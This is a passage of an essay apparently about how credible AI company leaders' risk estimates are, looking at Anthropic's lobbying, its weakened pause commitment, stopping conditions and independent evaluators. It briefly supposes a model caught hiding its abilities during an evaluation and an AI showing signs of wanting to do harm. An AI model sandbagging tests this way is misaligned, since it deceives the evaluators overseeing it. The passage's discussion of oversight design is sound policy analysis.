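A company head who believes there's a 20% chance of catastrophe ought to act somewhat differently because of it, though nobody can infer his exact estimate from his behavior. As with the evidence for callousness, the sacrifices he accepts are one place to look. Supporting a strict law counts for more than a voluntary delay, because the company can't cancel a law after a bad quarter.

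Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In October, a leaked draft of its proposed bill would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than nothing, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). In November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Lobbying for a bill on those terms would count for more than either document.

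A person who means his estimate should also be able to say beforehand what would make him stop. Compton, by his own account, could. When a podcaster asked Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, what would make him stop, he answered only for himself. A comment under Carlsmith's post quotes him as saying that he didn't think he could "draw a line in the sand", but that he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it was unclear what the AI wanted, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether the world would take it seriously or laugh and carry on.

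This is an honest answer, and Ivy's table shows why it matters how others are likely to respond. But it means nobody outside can tell when he would stop, and he may not know either. It is also easier to commit to a limit when it is far off. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. It weakened that promise in February 2026, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that such commitments made little sense for one company while its competitors were moving fast.

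A condition works best if it depends on an event that other people can observe. "We'll stop if my p(doom) reaches 30%" is nearly useless, because the speaker can avoid stopping by becoming more optimistic. He could instead promise that if evaluators catch a model hiding its abilities during a test, the company won't train a successor until the evaluators agree that the company understands why the model hid them. He could still break that promise, but other people would be able to tell.

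That requires evaluators who don't depend on the company's goodwill. Karpf asks who would pay evaluators with desks inside Anthropic. If they earn far less than the staff around them, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's backers pay them well, they may come to resemble the accountants who approved Enron's books. Bank supervisors avoid this problem because the state sends them and can impose fines. Invited outsiders can produce awkward findings, as METR did when it reported that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but they can't order anyone to act on them. Amodei's proposed law would give that power to government agencies or to testers they license.

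Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. As things stand, the company will judge that progress itself, with a rival perhaps a few weeks behind it. It could publish now what would count as enough progress and let METR announce whether it had met that standard. That would make it much harder for Anthropic to start training in January merely because the planned delay had ended.
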